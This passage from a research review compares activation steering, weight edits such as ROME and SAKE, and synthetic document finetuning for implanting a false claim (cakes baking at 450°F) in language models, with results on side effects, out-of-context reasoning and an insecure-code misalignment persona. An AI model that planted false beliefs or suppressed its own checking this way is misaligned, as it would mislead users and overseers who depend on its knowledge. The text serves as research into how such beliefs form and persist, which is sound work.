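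The measurements of resistance to challenge come from single prompts. There are no published results for steered facts in a debate, or when the model has to find the error in its own answer. Such tests would also need to control for reduced self-checking, which steering can cause. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a fixed vector that discourages reasoning models from doubting their work. Adding it at paragraph breaks cut the length of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, models of every size lost 3 to 7 points, and the vector did not separate necessary checks from unneeded ones. If a vector for the 450°F claim also suppressed checking, the claim would survive scrutiny because the model checked it less.

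Some results on internal resemblance follow from a method's design. SAKE changes only the final layer, so a truth probe in a middle layer gives exactly the same readings for a question as it did before the edit. On a representational account of belief, the model still represents the old fact as true when it reads the question. MEGA steers many layers, so a probe could in principle find a real change, but only if it sits after the steered layers. Nobody seems to have tried this with an implanted fact.

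There is more evidence on whether steering leaves other beliefs and abilities intact, and much of it is unfavourable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, 19 of them forms of activation steering, on two Gemma 2 models. It tested whether the methods could make the models express 500 concepts in ordinary answers, not whether they could make the models believe facts. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt also did more overall damage to fluency, general ability and safety. The damage generally increased with the strength of steering, and tended to be worse when the questions were in languages other than English. For facts, the relevant test is whether the model's other answers about the same subject stay the same. Cao and colleagues found that about a third of these answers stayed the same in Llama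 2 with MEGA, compared with just over half with ROME.

One advantage of steering is that removing the vector restores the original model exactly. By contrast, Scialanga and colleagues cite evidence that reversing a weight edit with a second edit fails to restore the model and can damage it further.

How a steered claim affects later learning is untested. The training objective suggests that its effect would differ from that of an ordinary belief, because tokens that already have high probability produce smaller updates. If researchers trained a model on documents about baking cakes at 450°F while a steering vector kept "450" probable, training would encode less of the claim in the weights, and much of the claim might disappear once they removed the vector.

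### Whether unchanged weights make steering shallow

A common reason for calling steering shallow is that it leaves the weights alone. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts steering and fine-tuning into a single formula, which shows that this is a weak argument. Suppose part of a layer takes an input *x* and computes Wx + c, where the bias *c* is a vector that the layer adds to every input. With steering, the result is

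Wx + c + αv = Wx + (c + αv).

Adding a constant vector is therefore the same as changing the bias. Someone could save the new bias with the rest of the weights, and the model would behave identically without any intervention at runtime, for as long as any other change to the weights would last. This would no longer count as steering in the usual sense, but if the steered model did not believe the claim, it would be odd to say that saving the vector made the model believe it.

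This equivalence requires that the vector have a fixed strength and apply at every position. It does not cover SAKE, which acts only on selected prompts and uses a matrix as well as a vector. If the model's output matrix is *U*, SAKE's map changes the output scores from Uh to

U(Ah + d) = (UA)h + Ud, where d = μₜ − Aμₛ.

For those prompts, SAKE is equivalent to using a different output matrix and adding a bias. The term "steering" describes how researchers apply SAKE more than what it computes.

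*Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering into editing by using steering directions to change individual components of a model. In tests on two small models, the edits increased the models' preference for true answers over plausible false ones more than three other methods did when the loss of other abilities was similar. The form of an intervention can therefore affect its side effects even when its purpose stays the same.

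A more important difference between steering and a weight change is whether the change depends on the input. A rank-one update adds to *W* a column vector *u* multiplied by a row vector *a*ᵀ, so the output becomes

(W + uaᵀ)x + c = Wx + c + (a·x)u.

A rank-one update always adds the same vector *u*, scaled by the number a·x. If a·x is 1 on text about cakes and 0 on text about tax returns, the update adds *u* only on the text about cakes. The update is therefore a steering vector with a gate. ROME uses this form, with a gate that responds to the subject's key.

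The rank-one experiment by Slocum and colleagues showed that SDF can work in this form too, although producing strong belief took ten passes through the documents, or some 200 million tokens. The experiment does not test steering, because the updates had gates and LoRA usually changes many matrices at once.

### Steering vectors inside fine-tuned models

Other research, on out-of-context reasoning, suggests that fine-tuning sometimes does little more than add a steering vector. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses information from its fine-tuning data to answer quite different questions later. For example, after training on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, some models can name the city and answer further questions about it, although no training example identified it.

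In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with rank-64 LoRA in a single layer. They recorded what the update added to the activations at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along one line, although the update could have used 64 directions.

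They then extracted that direction and added it to the original model as a fixed vector. On a task where the model had to identify an unnamed mathematical function, the vector reproduced some of the reasoning, though less reliably than the full update. Vectors they trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks about functions, locations and attitudes to risk. When they decoded the direction from a model trained to make safe choices, the top words included "cautious" and "lowering". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this analysis to models trained to write insecure code or to play a word game.

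The city task is the best evidence that a vector can convey a claim's consequences along with the claim itself. The vector acted only on the codename, yet the model could answer further questions about the city. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of the city, linked to everything it knew about the place, and that training found a vector that activated this representation. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) is consistent with this explanation.

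*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning nearly as much as training all the weights did, and that LoRA closed most of the remaining gap. Its working assumption is that a vector can amplify features a model already has but can't create new ones.

That assumption would limit steering for many false claims. A model has learned a great deal about London, but it has no existing representation of a world where cakes bake at 450°F. A vector that made cakes resemble pizzas might produce the intended temperature, but it could also add tomato sauce to the recipe. SDF can supply the missing details because its documents describe that world at length.

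Evidence also suggests that beliefs implanted by SDF are more than a constant vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes traces that appear even on unrelated text. These traces are the part of the change that does not depend on the input, and adding ordinary web text to the training data mostly removes them. Slocum and colleagues trained their main SDF models with such text, and the models still held most of the implanted claims. Those claims therefore probably depend on changes that take effect mainly when the subject comes up, as a gated update would.

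### Training data and the form of the change

Scialanga and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how much an intervention's data and form matter. They tested a constant vector built from the same large set of prompts as SAKE. Comparing it with the single vector mainly shows the effect of more data, and comparing it with SAKE shows the effect of adding the matrix. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

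| Test and model | Vector from a pair of prompts | Vector from many prompts | Matrix and vector from many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, GPT-2 XL | 29.8 | 35.5 | 84.9 |
| Paraphrases, Llama 2 | 33.7 | 40.7 | 82.0 |
| Further facts, GPT-2 XL | 26.6 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| Further facts, Llama 2 | 9.6 | 20.8 | 44.3 |

The matrix accounted for most of the difference on paraphrases. On further facts, better data helped much more than the matrix in GPT-2 XL, while both helped in Llama 2. The two vector methods may also have differed in other settings, so the effect of the data is less certain than that of the matrix.

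More data does not help every method. Scialanga and colleagues also gave MEMIT ten implications of each fact as additional edits. Llama 2 then answered 17.2% of the questions about further facts, still fewer than it did when edited with ROME without the implications.

In studies that keep the form fixed, data has a strong effect. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that LoRA stored knowledge much better from synthetic material than from the raw text, that more of this material helped, and that combining formats helped further. In the document-diversity experiment by Slocum and colleagues, varying the documents greatly improved generalisation without changing their number.

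The form of an update can still affect what a model learns from the same data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code, using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. At higher ranks, the model wrote more insecure code but showed less general misalignment, with close to none at rank 64. Restricting the update to a lower rank seems to have favoured a broad change of character over a narrow skill. However, the pattern did not appear in two smaller models, and each result came from a single training run. The higher-rank models also fitted the training data better, so rank may not have been the only cause.

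These results make the training data a more likely reason for SDF's success than the weight changes themselves, but they don't rule out an important role for the gate. A direct test would compare a single steering vector, trained on SDF's 40,000 documents with the model's own weights frozen, to a rank-one weight update trained on the same documents in the same layer. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, the vector has 8,192 adjustable numbers and the rank-one update has 16,384, so the main difference is the gate. If the steered model used 450°F in recipes and maintenance budgets as readily as the updated model, the weak results for steering so far would probably be due to how researchers have built the vectors. If the steered model only talked about cakes more often, the gate would be essential for implanting the claim.
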